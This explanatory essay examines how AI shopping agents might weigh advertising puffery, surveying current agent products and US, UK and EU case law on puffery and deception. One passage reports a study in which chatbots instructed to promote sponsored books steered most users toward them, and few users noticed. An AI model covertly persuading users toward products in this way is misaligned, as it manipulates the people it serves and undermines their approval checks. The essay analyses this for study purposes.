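# Should AI purchasing agents discount claims the law treats as harmless puffery?

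## Puffery, the reasonable consumer and the AI purchasing agent

Puffery is a boast too vague or too exaggerated for the law to treat as a statement of fact. Advertisers may use it without proof, because courts and regulators assume that sensible buyers do not rely on it. They formed that assumption about human shoppers. AI systems now do part of the shopping, and they read the same sales copy. Take a listing for wireless headphones at $79, with these lines under the photograph:

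- World-class sound
- Chosen by over 10,000 customers
- Battery life: 30 hours

"World-class sound" is puffery. Engineers can measure distortion and frequency response, but nobody has fixed how good the measurements must be for sound to count as world-class, so no result would prove the seller wrong. The battery figure is a checkable claim, meaning one that evidence could show to be true or false, whether or not anyone has checked it. A tester could time how long the headphones play at a set volume before they stop. A careful buyer would also want to know how loud the music was and whether the noise cancelling was on, but the seller could answer both questions.

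"Chosen by over 10,000 customers" can also be checked against the seller's order records, though probably nobody outside the company has seen them. The claim looks like data, but a buyer may learn very little from it even if it is true. Ten thousand orders over ten years could be a poor result for a pair of headphones, and the total may include people who returned them.

A claim is actionable if a seller can face liability when it is false or misleading. Most actionable claims are checkable, but some checkable claims are not actionable. Suppose the seller also says that a firm in Ohio printed the box, when the firm was in Indiana. Evidence could show that the statement is false, but hardly any buyer would care, and US law on deceptive advertising also requires a claim to be material, meaning likely to affect a buyer's decision. A claim about battery life easily meets that requirement. Boasts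 are harder to reconcile with it, because a seller presumably writes "world-class" to affect a decision, while the legal treatment of the phrase rests on the view that it won't. Whether a phrase is actionable also depends on context, since courts sometimes find that the surrounding words give a vague phrase a factual meaning.

Factual claims also need substantiation, which is evidence the seller must hold before making them. A US company that advertises 30 hours of battery life and runs its first test only after a complaint has broken this rule, even if the test shows 31 hours. "World-class sound" needs no such evidence. Substantiation normally stays with the seller, so a buyer comparing two listings that say "30 hours" can't tell if one company ran a hundred tests and the other ran none.

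### The hypothetical buyer and the artificial one

Whether an advertisement is false depends on what it means, and among millions of readers somebody will misread almost anything. US courts and regulators therefore ask how a reasonable consumer, a hypothetical buyer of ordinary sense, would understand the words. A seller cannot escape through a technically true reading that only a lawyer would spot, and is not liable for a misreading that only a very credulous person would make. The EU and UK counterpart is the average consumer, whom the law describes as reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. If such a buyer would not take a piece of puffery like "world-class sound" as a factual report, the phrase does not deceive in the legal sense. The reasonable consumer is a standard for judging sellers, not a survey finding about shoppers or a guide designed to tell them how to shop.

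An AI purchasing agent is an AI system that compares products and chooses or buys one for a user. Given a request such as "headphones for long flights, under $100", the agent searches, opens listings and feeds their text to a language model, which picks a product or draws up a shortlist. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that the entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukėnas inspected the code of Muse, Meta's agent, and found two ways it looks for products. Muse can browse almost any website, though slowly, or pull items from a structured catalogue run by Shopify, the e-commerce platform. A catalogue can list battery life in its own field, whereas an ordinary web page mixes specifications and boasts in the same text. In both cases, much of the text comes from the seller.

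The agent then pays. Kaziukėnas found that Muse can type card details into a shop's form as a person would, or send the order through interfaces that Shopify and the payments company Stripe provide. TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* describes a UK trial in which an agent paid directly from a bank account instead. The model's training and instructions, rather than any step in this sequence, have to separate the boast from the battery figure, and experiments are needed to show how well they do it.

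### Shopping agents in late 2026

*AI shopping agents*, a guide to the UK rules by the law firm CMS, distinguishes agents that assist by suggesting products for a person to buy from agents that also complete the purchase. Agents that only assist are still the norm. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45 percent of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that roughly 23 percent made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), 59.7 percent of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's website. Amazon blocks other companies' agents, so a person or Amazon's own assistant must have completed most of those orders.

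AI agents that can carry out purchases reached the mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September and in the UK in November. Before the UK launch, it had more than 11 million users in the US and Canada (Ingham, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, 2026). A user can ask Muse to look for a gift, then close the app while it compares options. Meta says the user must approve each purchase separately at checkout, even after connecting the store and saving a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026).

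OpenAI has a similar rule. Its ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November, lets agents pay without access to the user's card details, but only with the user's approval and a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). It began with US Pro subscribers, through agents that OpenAI calls dots. OpenAI had tried a similar feature, "Instant Checkout", in autumn 2025 but quickly moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

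Amazon goes further on payment. A US customer can tell its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, to buy a particular pair of headphones at $75 or less, and Amazon says the assistant will buy them automatically, using the default payment method, when the price drops. The customer agrees once, in advance. In Rufus, Amazon's earlier assistant, customers did this by ticking a box labeled "Auto Buy", according to Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*. But the customer has already chosen the headphones, so only the timing is left to the software, and a boast in the listing doesn't affect that.

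Amazon's assistant chooses products in a feature called Scheduled Actions, for example when a customer asks for healthy children's snacks every month. Amazon says the assistant does the research and adds items to the cart, which the customer then reviews before checking out. With another feature, Buy for Me, the customer taps a product from an outside store and Amazon handles the checkout. Across these three companies' products, the software pays without further approval only when a person has chosen the item.

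The clearest exception is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run themselves with access to their own accounts. CMS reports that giving it a prepaid debit card is becoming widespread among its users. CMS offers a hypothetical instruction to buy a blue men's T-shirt in size XL, from any store, for between £30 and £40. An agent with that instruction and a funded card could choose and pay for a shirt without anyone seeing it first. No figures show how many people shop this way, but they are probably few compared with Muse's 11 million.

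Retailers set their own limits. QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout, PYMNTS reports. Shopify's policy requires agents buying on someone's behalf to include human review, according to PPC Land. An agent that cannot access a retailer's site may never read its listings, so these decisions affect what it can compare as well as where it can pay.

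Final approval protects a buyer from puffery less than it might seem to. By the time a person sees the approval request, the agent has read the listings and dropped most of the candidates. If it rejected a better pair of headphones because the description was duller, a request to confirm the chosen pair won't show that. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports Meta's view that people who have to approve every small action start approving reflexively, which is why Muse asks only about the more sensitive ones.

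Experiments by Salvi and colleagues give some idea of how well people notice biased recommendations. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books in a large catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 readers choose an e-book from it. When a conventional search engine ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent of participants picked one. When a chatbot was instructed to promote those books, 61.2 percent did, and only about 22 percent of that group reported noticing any bias. Adding a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning lowered the rate to 55.5 percent, which was not a statistically significant drop. The figures do not apply directly to an agent working for the buyer, because these chatbots were instructed to sell.

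In another condition of the same study, perhaps more relevant to puffery, the chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally. There, 26.8 percent of participants chose a sponsored book, not significantly more than with the search engine. This suggests that the wording of a recommendation matters much more than its position. An agent that repeated "world-class sound" to its user as its own assessment would weaken the check that the user's approval is supposed to provide.

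### Liability and weight

Deciding what sellers should be liable for does not settle how much weight an agent should give to what they write, or vice versa. The two questions are easy to confuse because the legal rule on puffery comes with a theory of how buyers behave.

A judge who holds "world-class sound" to be actionable exposes the seller to damages or an order to stop, and the ruling will influence other companies with similar slogans. Too strict a line would penalize ordinary enthusiasm and fill the courts with disputes over wording. When an agent ignores the phrase, the seller loses a sale at worst, and the agent needs only a sensible estimate of which headphones will suit the user, not proof of deception. Someone could therefore think the law has puffery about right and still want agents to ignore it. Someone else could think sellers should be liable for more of their boasts, and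 that agents should then give those boasts more weight.

Liability also does not guarantee that a claim deserves belief. The seller of the headphones can be liable if "chosen by over 10,000 customers" is false, but an anonymous marketplace seller who can close one account and open another may not fear a lawsuit much. A court deciding whether the claim was deceptive does not need to consider how much the threat of a lawsuit deters this particular seller, though that can be the most important thing for a buyer to know.

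CMS notes that under the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the company that provides an agent may itself commit a misleading practice if the agent misinterprets a retailer's information and the user buys because of the mistake. An agent's standard of evidence can therefore have legal consequences for its provider, though the seller's liability for the original listing is a separate question.

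### What an agent would do if it discounted a boast

Discounting a statement means giving it less weight than its wording suggests, or none at all. But telling a shopping agent to "discount puffery" could mean quite different behaviour. Suppose a second pair of headphones also costs $79, runs for 30 hours and has the same customer count, but comes with no boast about the sound.

An agent might give the boast no weight and choose as if the page had never included "world-class sound". The two pairs then tie, and the agent has to choose on some other basis, such as the delivery date or the warranty. This version is easy to test, at least in principle, by running the agent many times with the phrase and many times without it to see whether its choices shift.

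Or the agent might count the boast against the product and favour the plainer listing. This goes beyond the ordinary meaning of "discount" by giving the boast negative weight, and it penalises a seller for a writing style unless boasting is a sign of a worse product or a less reliable seller. It may be such a sign if sellers of poor headphones boast more often than sellers of good ones, or if a seller who relies on empty words is also less reliable about battery life.

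The last option is to ask for evidence before relying on the claim. The agent could look for an independent laboratory review or a blind listening test and, if it finds one, rely on that instead of the adjective. For the customer count, it could ask for verified sales. "World-class sound" is harder because the agent must first decide what evidence would count, and every search takes time. Often it will find nothing and still have to choose a pair of headphones. An instruction to ask for evidence is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies whether the agent should ignore a boast it finds no evidence for, hold it against the seller, or believe it anyway.

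## Where courts and regulators draw the line between puffery and fact

An agent that discounts boasts but not facts has to tell them apart, and case law is the obvious place to look for a method. Most of the American cases arise under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, a federal statute that lets companies sue competitors over false advertising. Shoppers can't sue under it, so the arguments about what a shopper would believe usually come from lawyers for rival companies.

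To win a false advertising suit, a company must prove that the advertisement makes a false or misleading statement of fact, that the statement deceived or could have deceived a substantial part of its audience, that the deception was material, and that the company was injured or probably will be. A suit over puffery fails the first requirement because puffery makes no statement of fact.

The Fifth Circuit's decision in *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000), which other federal appeals courts have since followed, describes two forms of puffery. One is vague praise, a claim of superiority so general that a buyer can take it only as the seller's opinion. The other is obvious exaggeration, a boast on which no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying. "World-class sound" is vague praise, while "loud enough to wake the dead" is obvious exaggeration. Unlike the vague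 praise, the exaggeration could easily be shown false by a test, but nobody needs the test to know that.

Puffery covers some checkable claims. *On Puffery* (Tushnet, 2019) gives the example of "the cheapest prices in the universe", which looks like a factual statement about prices, but courts can dismiss it as too exaggerated to believe. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, takes a similar approach to exaggeration in its 1983 statement on deception.

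### Better ingredients, better pizza

Papa John's adopted the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." in 1995. Two years later Pizza Hut, then the largest US pizza chain, dared anyone to find a better pizza, and Papa John's responded with a national campaign. In some of the ads, Papa John's said it made its sauce from fresh, vine-ripened tomatoes while its competitors used remanufactured paste, and its dough with filtered water while the "biggest chain" used whatever came out of the tap. The slogan appeared at or near the end of each of these ads.

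Pizza Hut sued Papa John's in 1998 over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." and over ads about its sauce, its dough and a taste test it had won. A jury found the slogan and the sauce and dough ads false or misleading, but cleared the taste-test ads. The trial judge barred Papa John's from using the slogan or the word "better" to describe its pizza or ingredients, and awarded Pizza Hut $467,619.75. The Fifth Circuit reversed the judgment.

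The appeals judges first considered the slogan alone. They held that "better" has no measurable meaning as a description of pizza, and that what makes one ingredient better than another is a matter of taste without further description. Joining the two phrases didn't help Pizza Hut, because even a customer who understood that the pizza was better because of its ingredients had no way to measure "better". The judges also noted that Pizza Hut advertised "The Best Pizza Under One Roof".

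The court read Papa John's four-word slogan differently when it appeared alongside the sauce and dough ads. In those ads, Papa John's attributed the improvement to fresh-pack tomatoes, fresh dough and filtered water. The court concluded that the company had "given definition to the word 'better'", so the slogan had become a statement of fact.

It was also misleading. Pizza Hut didn't dispute what the ads said about tomatoes or water, but the ads suggested that these differences produced superior ingredients. By the time they went onto a pizza, the two companies' sauces had essentially the same consistency and water content. An expert for Pizza Hut testified that people said they preferred fresh dough to frozen but could not tell the two apart in taste tests.

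Pizza Hut still lost because it didn't prove materiality, meaning that the misleading message tended to influence purchases. Courts assume that a literally false advertisement misled consumers, but these ads were literally true, so Pizza Hut needed evidence. It had a survey about the slogan on pizza boxes, but the trial judge had excluded it. Two other surveys concerned the taste-test ads, which the jury had cleared. Pizza Hut also relied on Papa John's own market research, in which 48 percent of respondents believed the company had better ingredients than other national chains. The court said the research didn't show whether people got that belief from the ads or from eating the pizza.

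Pizza Hut lost because it failed to prove that customers relied on the slogan, which is much weaker than a finding that they ignored it. A seller can therefore escape liability for a message that judges consider both factual and misleading.

The judges also rejected the idea that the comparisons had permanently changed the slogan's meaning. Even on a generous reading, only 31 of the 278 print and television ads in dispute could count as sauce or dough ads, and there was no evidence that customers recalled those comparisons whenever they saw the slogan elsewhere. So "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." could be a factual claim in a commercial about tomato paste but puffery on a pizza box.

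### Whether anyone could measure it

In *Castrol Inc. v. Pennzoil Company* (1993), the Third Circuit treated "better engine protection" as a claim of fact, though it sounds about as vague as "better pizza". Pennzoil had advertised that its motor oil "outperforms any leading motor oil against viscosity breakdown" and gave engines longer life and better protection. Heat and mechanical stress can reduce an oil's viscosity, or resistance to flow, leaving a thinner film between the moving parts of an engine.

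Pennzoil argued that the engine-protection claim was puffery. The court disagreed because comparative research could measure the protection, and because Pennzoil itself cited a test to support the claim. Both companies' oils passed one of the industry's two accepted tests for viscosity breakdown. On the other, more demanding test, all of Castrol's oils met European car makers' standard, but two of Pennzoil's grades failed it. Pennzoil relied on a different procedure, which engineers had developed to compare successive batches of the same oil. The appeals court upheld, over a dissent, the trial judge's finding that the claims were literally false.

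Pennzoil's claim contained no number, and the sentence on engine protection named no competitor. The court said a direct comparison was unnecessary. Otherwise, Ford could have advertised the Pinto, which was notorious for fuel-tank fires after rear collisions, as having the best rear-end protection as long as it named no other car. The important difference between oil and pizza seems to be that engineers broadly agree on how to measure how well an oil holds up, while there is no agreed test for a better pizza.

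In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed Co.* (1997), the Ninth Circuit considered two advertising phrases for Bonsai, a turfgrass whose sellers said it grew slowly and so needed less mowing. The court held that "Less is More" was puffery, but that "50% Less Mowing" was a specific and measurable claim, for which the sellers cited tests at their research farm.

The trial judge had thought both lines were puffery, partly because the percentage didn't compare Bonsai with any specific competitor. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reason, citing Castrol's case. It also held that a jury could find simpler phrases such as "less mowing" and "slower growth" false even without the percentage.

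The competitors had a plausible complaint about the evidence. In a key test, the sellers compared grass clippings from March to May, apparently in the first spring after planting. Fall-planted Bonsai starts its spring growth about a month later than similar grasses, so a spring comparison could make it look slow-growing even if the mature grass wasn't. The competitors' expert analysed six other tests and found no significant difference in clippings, with two exceptions that he attributed to other factors. But the appeals court decided only that the claim should go to trial, and did not find that "50% Less Mowing" was false.

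Claims of popularity are harder to classify. The Eighth Circuit case *American Italian Pasta Company v. New World Pasta Company* (2004) concerned the phrase "America's Favorite Pasta" on packets of Mueller's pasta. Both companies agreed that Barilla sold the most dried pasta in the country and that Mueller's was a regional brand, so the phrase was false if it was a claim about sales.

The court held that calling Mueller's pasta a "favorite" was puffery. The word means well liked, which doesn't correspond to any particular sales figure or market share. The judges gave the example of a shopper whose favourite cut of meat is beef tenderloin but who seldom buys it because it is expensive. They added that the result might be different if the claim named a specific person or identifiable group. For example, a claim that Mueller's was the favourite pasta of Judge Michael Melloy, who sat on the panel,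 could be checked by asking him.

The packets also said that Mueller's used "100% pure semolina" and invited customers to "taste why" it was America's favourite. This is a little like the sauce and dough ads, since it gives a factual reason for a boast. The court thought it made no difference, because the same paragraph also gave reasons that can't be measured, such as great taste. Papa John's had also compared each ingredient with its competitors' version, though the court did not rely on this difference. Mueller's made no such comparison, and a competitor would have struggled to say what the semolina was supposed to prove.

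The word "first" makes a claim of popularity more specific. The Seventh Circuit's *Mead Johnson & Co. v. Abbott Laboratories* (2000) concerned the phrase "1st Choice of Doctors" on the packaging of the infant formula Similac. The judges read it as a factual claim that more doctors preferred Similac than any competing formula, though not necessarily a majority, just as Bill Clinton was the voters' first choice in 1992 with 43 percent of the vote. In the surveys least favourable to Similac, between 25 and 48 percent of respondents ranked it first, and its main competitor never came out ahead.

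The same judges recognized that such a claim could be true and still mislead. They imagined that 1.1 percent of pediatricians preferred Similac, 1 percent preferred its closest competitor, 0.9 percent preferred something else, and the other 97 percent thought all the formulas worked equally well. Similac would then be "first", but a parent would learn almost nothing from the claim.

In both popularity cases, the courts did not let surveys decide what the words meant. In New World's survey, 33 percent of people took "America's Favorite Pasta" to mean the number one brand, but the Eighth Circuit set the result aside. It followed the Seventh Circuit, which had refused to let a survey turn "1st Choice" into a claim about a majority. The courts wanted companies to be able to predict their liability. Otherwise, a company might spend heavily on proving a claim, then be held liable for a meaning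 it never intended and the words don't plainly support. That concern is reasonable for a court, but it means a court can call a phrase puffery despite evidence that a third of buyers read it as fact.

### Exaggeration nobody would believe

Vague praise isn't a statement of fact because nobody can measure it. That reason doesn't apply to obvious exaggeration, as the Second Circuit's *Time Warner Cable, Inc. v. DIRECTV, Inc.* (2007) shows. DirecTV, a satellite television company, wanted to persuade owners of high-definition sets not to use cable. On the evidence before the court, the two services' high-definition pictures were equally good.

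In one commercial, the singer and actress Jessica Simpson told viewers they couldn't get the best picture without DirecTV. In another, William Shatner, playing Captain Kirk, praised the "amazing picture clarity" of DirecTV's high-definition service and remarked that "settling for cable would be illogical". The court read that remark together with the line before it and concluded that it made a factual claim that cable's high-definition picture was worse. Taken alone, the remark is only an insult to cable. In a preliminary ruling, the court held that Time Warner would probably succeed in proving both commercials literally false.

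DirecTV's internet banners split an image in two, with a sharp picture on the DirecTV side and a mass of coloured blocks under the label "Other TV". DirecTV admitted that the images misrepresented cable. The Second Circuit observed that the usual definition of puffery, which emphasises vague and broad language, doesn't suit pictures because they are normally specific. It still held that the banners were puffery, because the distortion was too extreme for any reasonable buyer to take at face value.

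The trial judge had reached the opposite conclusion. DirecTV's own evidence indicated that many buyers of high-definition sets were confused about what they would see on ordinary channels, and the judge thought some of them might believe the banners. The appeals court replied that no cable company could survive if its picture were unwatchable, and that even someone who knew nothing about cable would realise this.

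That is probably right about the banners, but it means judges classify an exaggeration by estimating what buyers already know, and in this case they disagreed. Judges could have ruled either way on a less extreme distortion, since it would have resembled a real fault. Oddly, the reasonable-buyer test can make a bigger lie safer for the seller.

### What turns a boast into a fact

According to *Types of Claims*, a guide to advertising law, courts and the FTC have often separated puffery from fact by considering whether a statement is general or specific, whether it is measurable, and whether the seller presents it as fact or opinion. These criteria overlap heavily, and the cases give a better idea of what a reader should look for.

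A number is the clearest sign of a factual claim, because it usually specifies a result that can be tested. Some claims with numbers are still puffery, such as "We're 110 percent committed to your comfort." A claim can also be factual without a number. In Castrol v. Pennzoil, the Third Circuit held that Pennzoil's claim to outperform any leading motor oil against viscosity breakdown was not puffery, because it was specific and measurable.

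Courts also become less willing to find puffery as a statement gets closer to comparative advertising, according to *Best Explanation and Update on Puffery You Will Ever Read* (2017), an article in *Antitrust*, a magazine for competition lawyers. Yet Papa John's could say "Better Pizza," which compares its pizza with every other pizza in America. A comparison seems to matter mostly when it concerns a property that people know how to measure. Naming a competitor makes the claim more definite, but Castrol's case shows that a seller can't avoid liability merely by leaving the name out.

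Citing a test has a similar effect. The words "tests conducted by our research farm" encourage readers to treat the percentage as a test result, which a competitor can challenge. An accepted test can matter even if the seller never mentions it, because it shows that the claim is measurable.

Judges don't always apply this distinction consistently. In a decision that FindLaw reproduces, the Ninth Circuit treated as puffery a claim that Hydro-Blok was the "easiest, quickest and most user-friendly" way to build a waterproof shower surround. Ease is a matter of opinion, but someone could time how long two systems take to install. Perhaps the court thought the vaguer words around "quickest" made it less precise. A different panel could probably have treated "quickest" as a factual claim without misstating the law.

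"Durable" is similarly hard to classify. In *Stern v. Maibec*, according to the advertising law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a manufacturer had described its roofing and siding shingles as "very durable" and needing very little maintenance. The court asked whether the words described a specific characteristic and how subjective they were. Durability is a specific characteristic, but "very" sets no threshold, so the two questions can lead to different conclusions.

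Context can make a phrase a factual claim or puffery. In the sauce ads, it gave "better" a factual meaning. In a food-labelling case that the law firm Kelley Drye describes in *Court Finds that Sunshine Reveals Puffery*, the label's fanciful language and drawings were among the court's reasons for thinking that consumers would not take the claims seriously. Kelley Drye also quotes the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, as calling the definition of puffery "more of an art than a science". An agent would therefore have to read the whole listing, including the pictures, because a list of forbidden adjectives would reproduce the legal distinction badly.

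### Warranties, rewards and the European rule

Warranty law, which lets buyers sue sellers for breaking promises about goods, draws a similar line. Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that US states have adopted with variations, a seller's factual statement or promise about goods creates an express warranty if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain. This applies even if the seller doesn't use the word "guarantee" or intend to create a warranty. But subsection 2 excludes statements of the goods' value and statements of "merely the seller's opinion or commendation of the goods" (quoted from New York's version on the New York State Senate website).

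In the earlier headphones example, "Battery life: 30 hours" would normally create a warranty, but "world-class sound" would not. If the battery lasts only 20 hours, the buyer can complain that the headphones don't match the description, even if the seller honestly believed the figure. The buyer doesn't have to show the kind of effect on consumers in general that Pizza Hut failed to prove, because the issue is what the seller promised.

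The most famous puffery defence in English law also failed because the seller had made a promise. In the 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company sold a device for inhaling carbolic acid vapour, supposedly to prevent influenza. It advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught the illness after using the ball three times a day as directed, according to Australian Contract Law's *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball*. Louisa Carlill used it as directed, caught influenza and asked for the money. The company replied that the advertisement was a "mere puff".

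The Court of Appeal rejected the puffery defence in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, decided in December 1892 and reported in 1893. The University of London's *A Classic Case Reviewed (Contract Law)* (2014) explains that the judges asked how a reasonable reader would understand the words, whatever the company had privately intended. The advertisement said that the company had deposited £1,000 with the Alliance Bank to show its sincerity, so a reader would reasonably infer that it meant to pay. Carlill did not have to prove that smoke balls were useless, because the company had promised money if a defined event happened, and it did.

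European law protects exaggeration more openly. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the test for advertising is normally its effect on the average consumer. If a practice affects only a group that the trader could foresee to be especially vulnerable, for instance because of age or credulity, Article 5(3) changes the test to the effect on an average member of that group. This does not affect the "common and legitimate" practice of making exaggerated statements or statements that advertisers don't mean literally.

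Because of where it appears, that sentence stops the extra protection for credulous people from turning every joke in an advertisement into a legal risk. It does not let sellers excuse a false battery figure as exaggeration, because an average consumer would take the figure literally.

The UK repeated the allowance in its 2008 consumer protection regulations. Business Companion, a guide to trading law for businesses, notes that the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the relevant parts of those regulations in April 2025. Under the Act, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause the average consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made, for example through a misleading action. An obvious exaggeration is lawful under this test as long as the average consumer wouldn't act on it.

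The CAP Code, the UK advertising industry's own code, is more explicit. It permits obvious exaggerations ("puffery") and claims that the average consumer is unlikely to take literally, provided they don't mislead. The UK and US rules probably lead to the same result for most product listings.

### When "AI" is the boast

"AI-powered" is a claim about how a product works, though it can read like puffery such as "world-class". Regulators and prosecutors have begun to hold companies to it. Overstating a product's use of AI, or what its AI can do, is usually called "AI washing".

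In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Saniger had told them that Nate used AI to complete purchases on retail websites. According to the indictment, the app automated effectively none of the purchases, and workers in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. Whether a person or a program fills in a checkout form is a matter of fact, even when the claim uses a fashionable term like "AI".

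The FTC's case against Workado in the same month involved something closer to ordinary product advertising. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content, and Workado settled. Under the reasoning of the turfgrass case, the claim was easy to classify as factual because it gave a number for a measurable property.

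NAD has dealt with less obvious claims. In June 2025 it reviewed Microsoft's claim that 67 to 75 percent of users said Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, made them more productive. NAD found that the underlying study measured whether people felt more productive, which did not support a claim that they were. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. In April 2025 NAD objected to Apple's use of "Available Now" above a group of AI features, some of which Apple had not yet released.

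These cases consist of an indictment, a settlement and two recommendations that companies follow voluntarily. None includes a court ruling on puffery, so they cannot be said to have changed the legal test. They do show how the existing test applies as software becomes easier to measure. "More productive" might once have passed as general praise for an office program, but when a company cites a survey to support it, people can ask what the survey measured. "Intelligent" on its own is probably still puffery.

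### Six claims from a headphone listing

The table applies the US cases to six phrases that a headphone seller might use. No court has ruled on these exact listings, so the classifications are predictions.

"Recommended by audio experts" is the hardest claim to classify. Unlike "1st Choice of Doctors", it gives no ranking, and like the claim in Judge Melloy's pasta case, it doesn't name anyone a buyer could ask. But it seems to mean that some people with relevant expertise recommended the headphones, and it would be false if none had. Recommendations from two reviewers might be enough to make it true, but it still wouldn't be very useful.

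| Claim | Likely classification | Reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "World-class sound" | Puffery | Nobody has set a standard for "world-class", and the Fifth Circuit treated "better" the same way | A chart beside it that compares distortion with competing models |
| "A product that people love" | Puffery | "People" identifies no group and "love" has no benchmark, much like "favorite" in the Eighth Circuit case | A defined group or a figure, such as "9 in 10 owners love it" |
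| "The #1 best-selling model" | Fact | Sales figures can establish a rank | Doubtful in scope: the seller may mean one shop, one week or one narrow category |
| "Recommended by audio experts" | **Doubtful**, probably fact | It implies that real experts made a recommendation, but gives no names, number or ranking | Naming the experts would make it clearly factual |
| "Blocks more noise than any leading brand" | Fact | A laboratory can compare noise reduction, and the Third Circuit required no named competitor | Very little, unless the surrounding text is plainly a joke |
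| "Silences a jet engine" | **Doubtful**, probably puffery | No headphones could do this literally, so it resembles the exaggeration in the Second Circuit case | A test result or a picture of an aircraft cabin, which could make it a claim about performance on flights |

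## How sceptical the law assumes consumers to be

To decide whether an exaggeration such as "Silences a jet engine" is puffery, judges must estimate what buyers know and how readily they believe what they read. US courts once assumed that buyers had very little knowledge or scepticism.

### From the credulous buyer to the reasonable one

In *FTC v. Standard Education Society* (1937), encyclopedia sellers had told people that the books were free and that they would pay only for an updating service, at a reduced price. In fact, that price was the usual one for the books and the service together. The U.S. Supreme Court held that citizens have no duty to suspect the honesty of those they deal with, and that laws protect "the trusting as well as the suspicious".

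Appeals judges soon extended this protection to people who believed rather unlikely claims. In *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944), the company selling "Rejuvenescence Cream" argued that no straight-thinking person would expect a cosmetic to make skin young again. The Second Circuit rejected this argument, which is roughly the puffery defence a lawyer would present today.

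In *Gelb v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944), the FTC objected to the claim that Clairol coloured hair permanently. Clairol did permanently colour the hair it was applied to, but the FTC took the claim to cover hair that hadn't grown yet. The judges thought it "scarcely possible" that any user could believe this, but they still upheld the part of the FTC's order that prohibited the claim.

The Second Circuit explained that the law protected the public, "that vast multitude which includes the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous", rather than experts. It quoted the phrase again in *Harsam Distributors, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1959), a case about the wording "Perfume Essence — Compounded in France". Someone in the perfume trade might have understood that only the essence came from France, but the court would not expect an ordinary purchaser to understand that.

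Under this approach, a seller could be liable for a mistake that hardly anyone made. By 1963 the FTC was retreating from the approach. It remarked in a decision that year that an American baker can use the name "Danish pastry" without legally deceiving anyone, even though a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

### The FTC's 1983 statement

The FTC made the narrower view its general policy in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter to a congressional committee. Under this policy, the agency can call an advertisement deceptive only if it finds a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.

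Two commissioners dissented. Before 1983, the FTC needed to show only that a statement had a "capacity to deceive". According to *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, a textbook chapter, critics objected that the new wording would make deception harder to prove.

Under the statement, a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and a material practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC might therefore have given more weight than the Eighth Circuit did to the survey about "America's Favorite Pasta", though it would first have had to decide that the minority's reading was reasonable.

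The FTC said it generally would not pursue obvious exaggeration or "puffing", meaning claims that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. It quoted an earlier decision in which it had described puffing as the kind of claim for which neither the agency nor the consumer would expect documentation. But the exemption ends where people start to believe the boast. When one company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC accepted that people use "miracle" for things that are not literally miraculous. It concluded, however, that among the seller's other gross exaggerations, the phrase would make buyers more likely to believe that the antenna was better than others.

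The agency also said it would generally not challenge claims about taste, feel, appearance and smell. Sound isn't on the list, though "world-class sound" seems to be the same kind of claim. But consumers can generally rely on expert opinion, so the FTC will generally regard a seller's report of it as a statement of fact. That strengthens the case for treating "Recommended by audio experts" as factual.

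The FTC presumes that express claims are material, citing the Supreme Court's view that a business that pays to promote its products presumably believes consumers are interested in the advertising. The FTC doesn't apply this presumption to puffery because it excludes puffery at an earlier step, when it considers what reasonable consumers take seriously. It cites no evidence that puffery fails to sell products.

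If a seller aims an advertisement at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. Its examples are children, the elderly and the terminally ill, who might be particularly susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. The rule can also help sellers, because the FTC judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

### How much a shopper reads

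Shoppers can't use the Lanham Act, so they usually sue under state consumer protection laws. Many of the important cases come from California, and federal judges often decide them before anyone has presented evidence. At that stage the judges accept the shopper's factual allegations and ask whether a reasonable consumer could plausibly have been misled. The shopper must show a probability that a significant portion of the public, or of the seller's target customers, could be misled while acting reasonably.

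The Ninth Circuit's *Williams v. Gerber* (2008) concerned Fruit Juice Snacks, which Gerber made for toddlers. The box showed oranges, peaches, strawberries and cherries, but the only juice in the product was white grape juice from concentrate, and the two main ingredients were corn syrup and sugar. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because parents could have found all this in the ingredient list on the side of the box.

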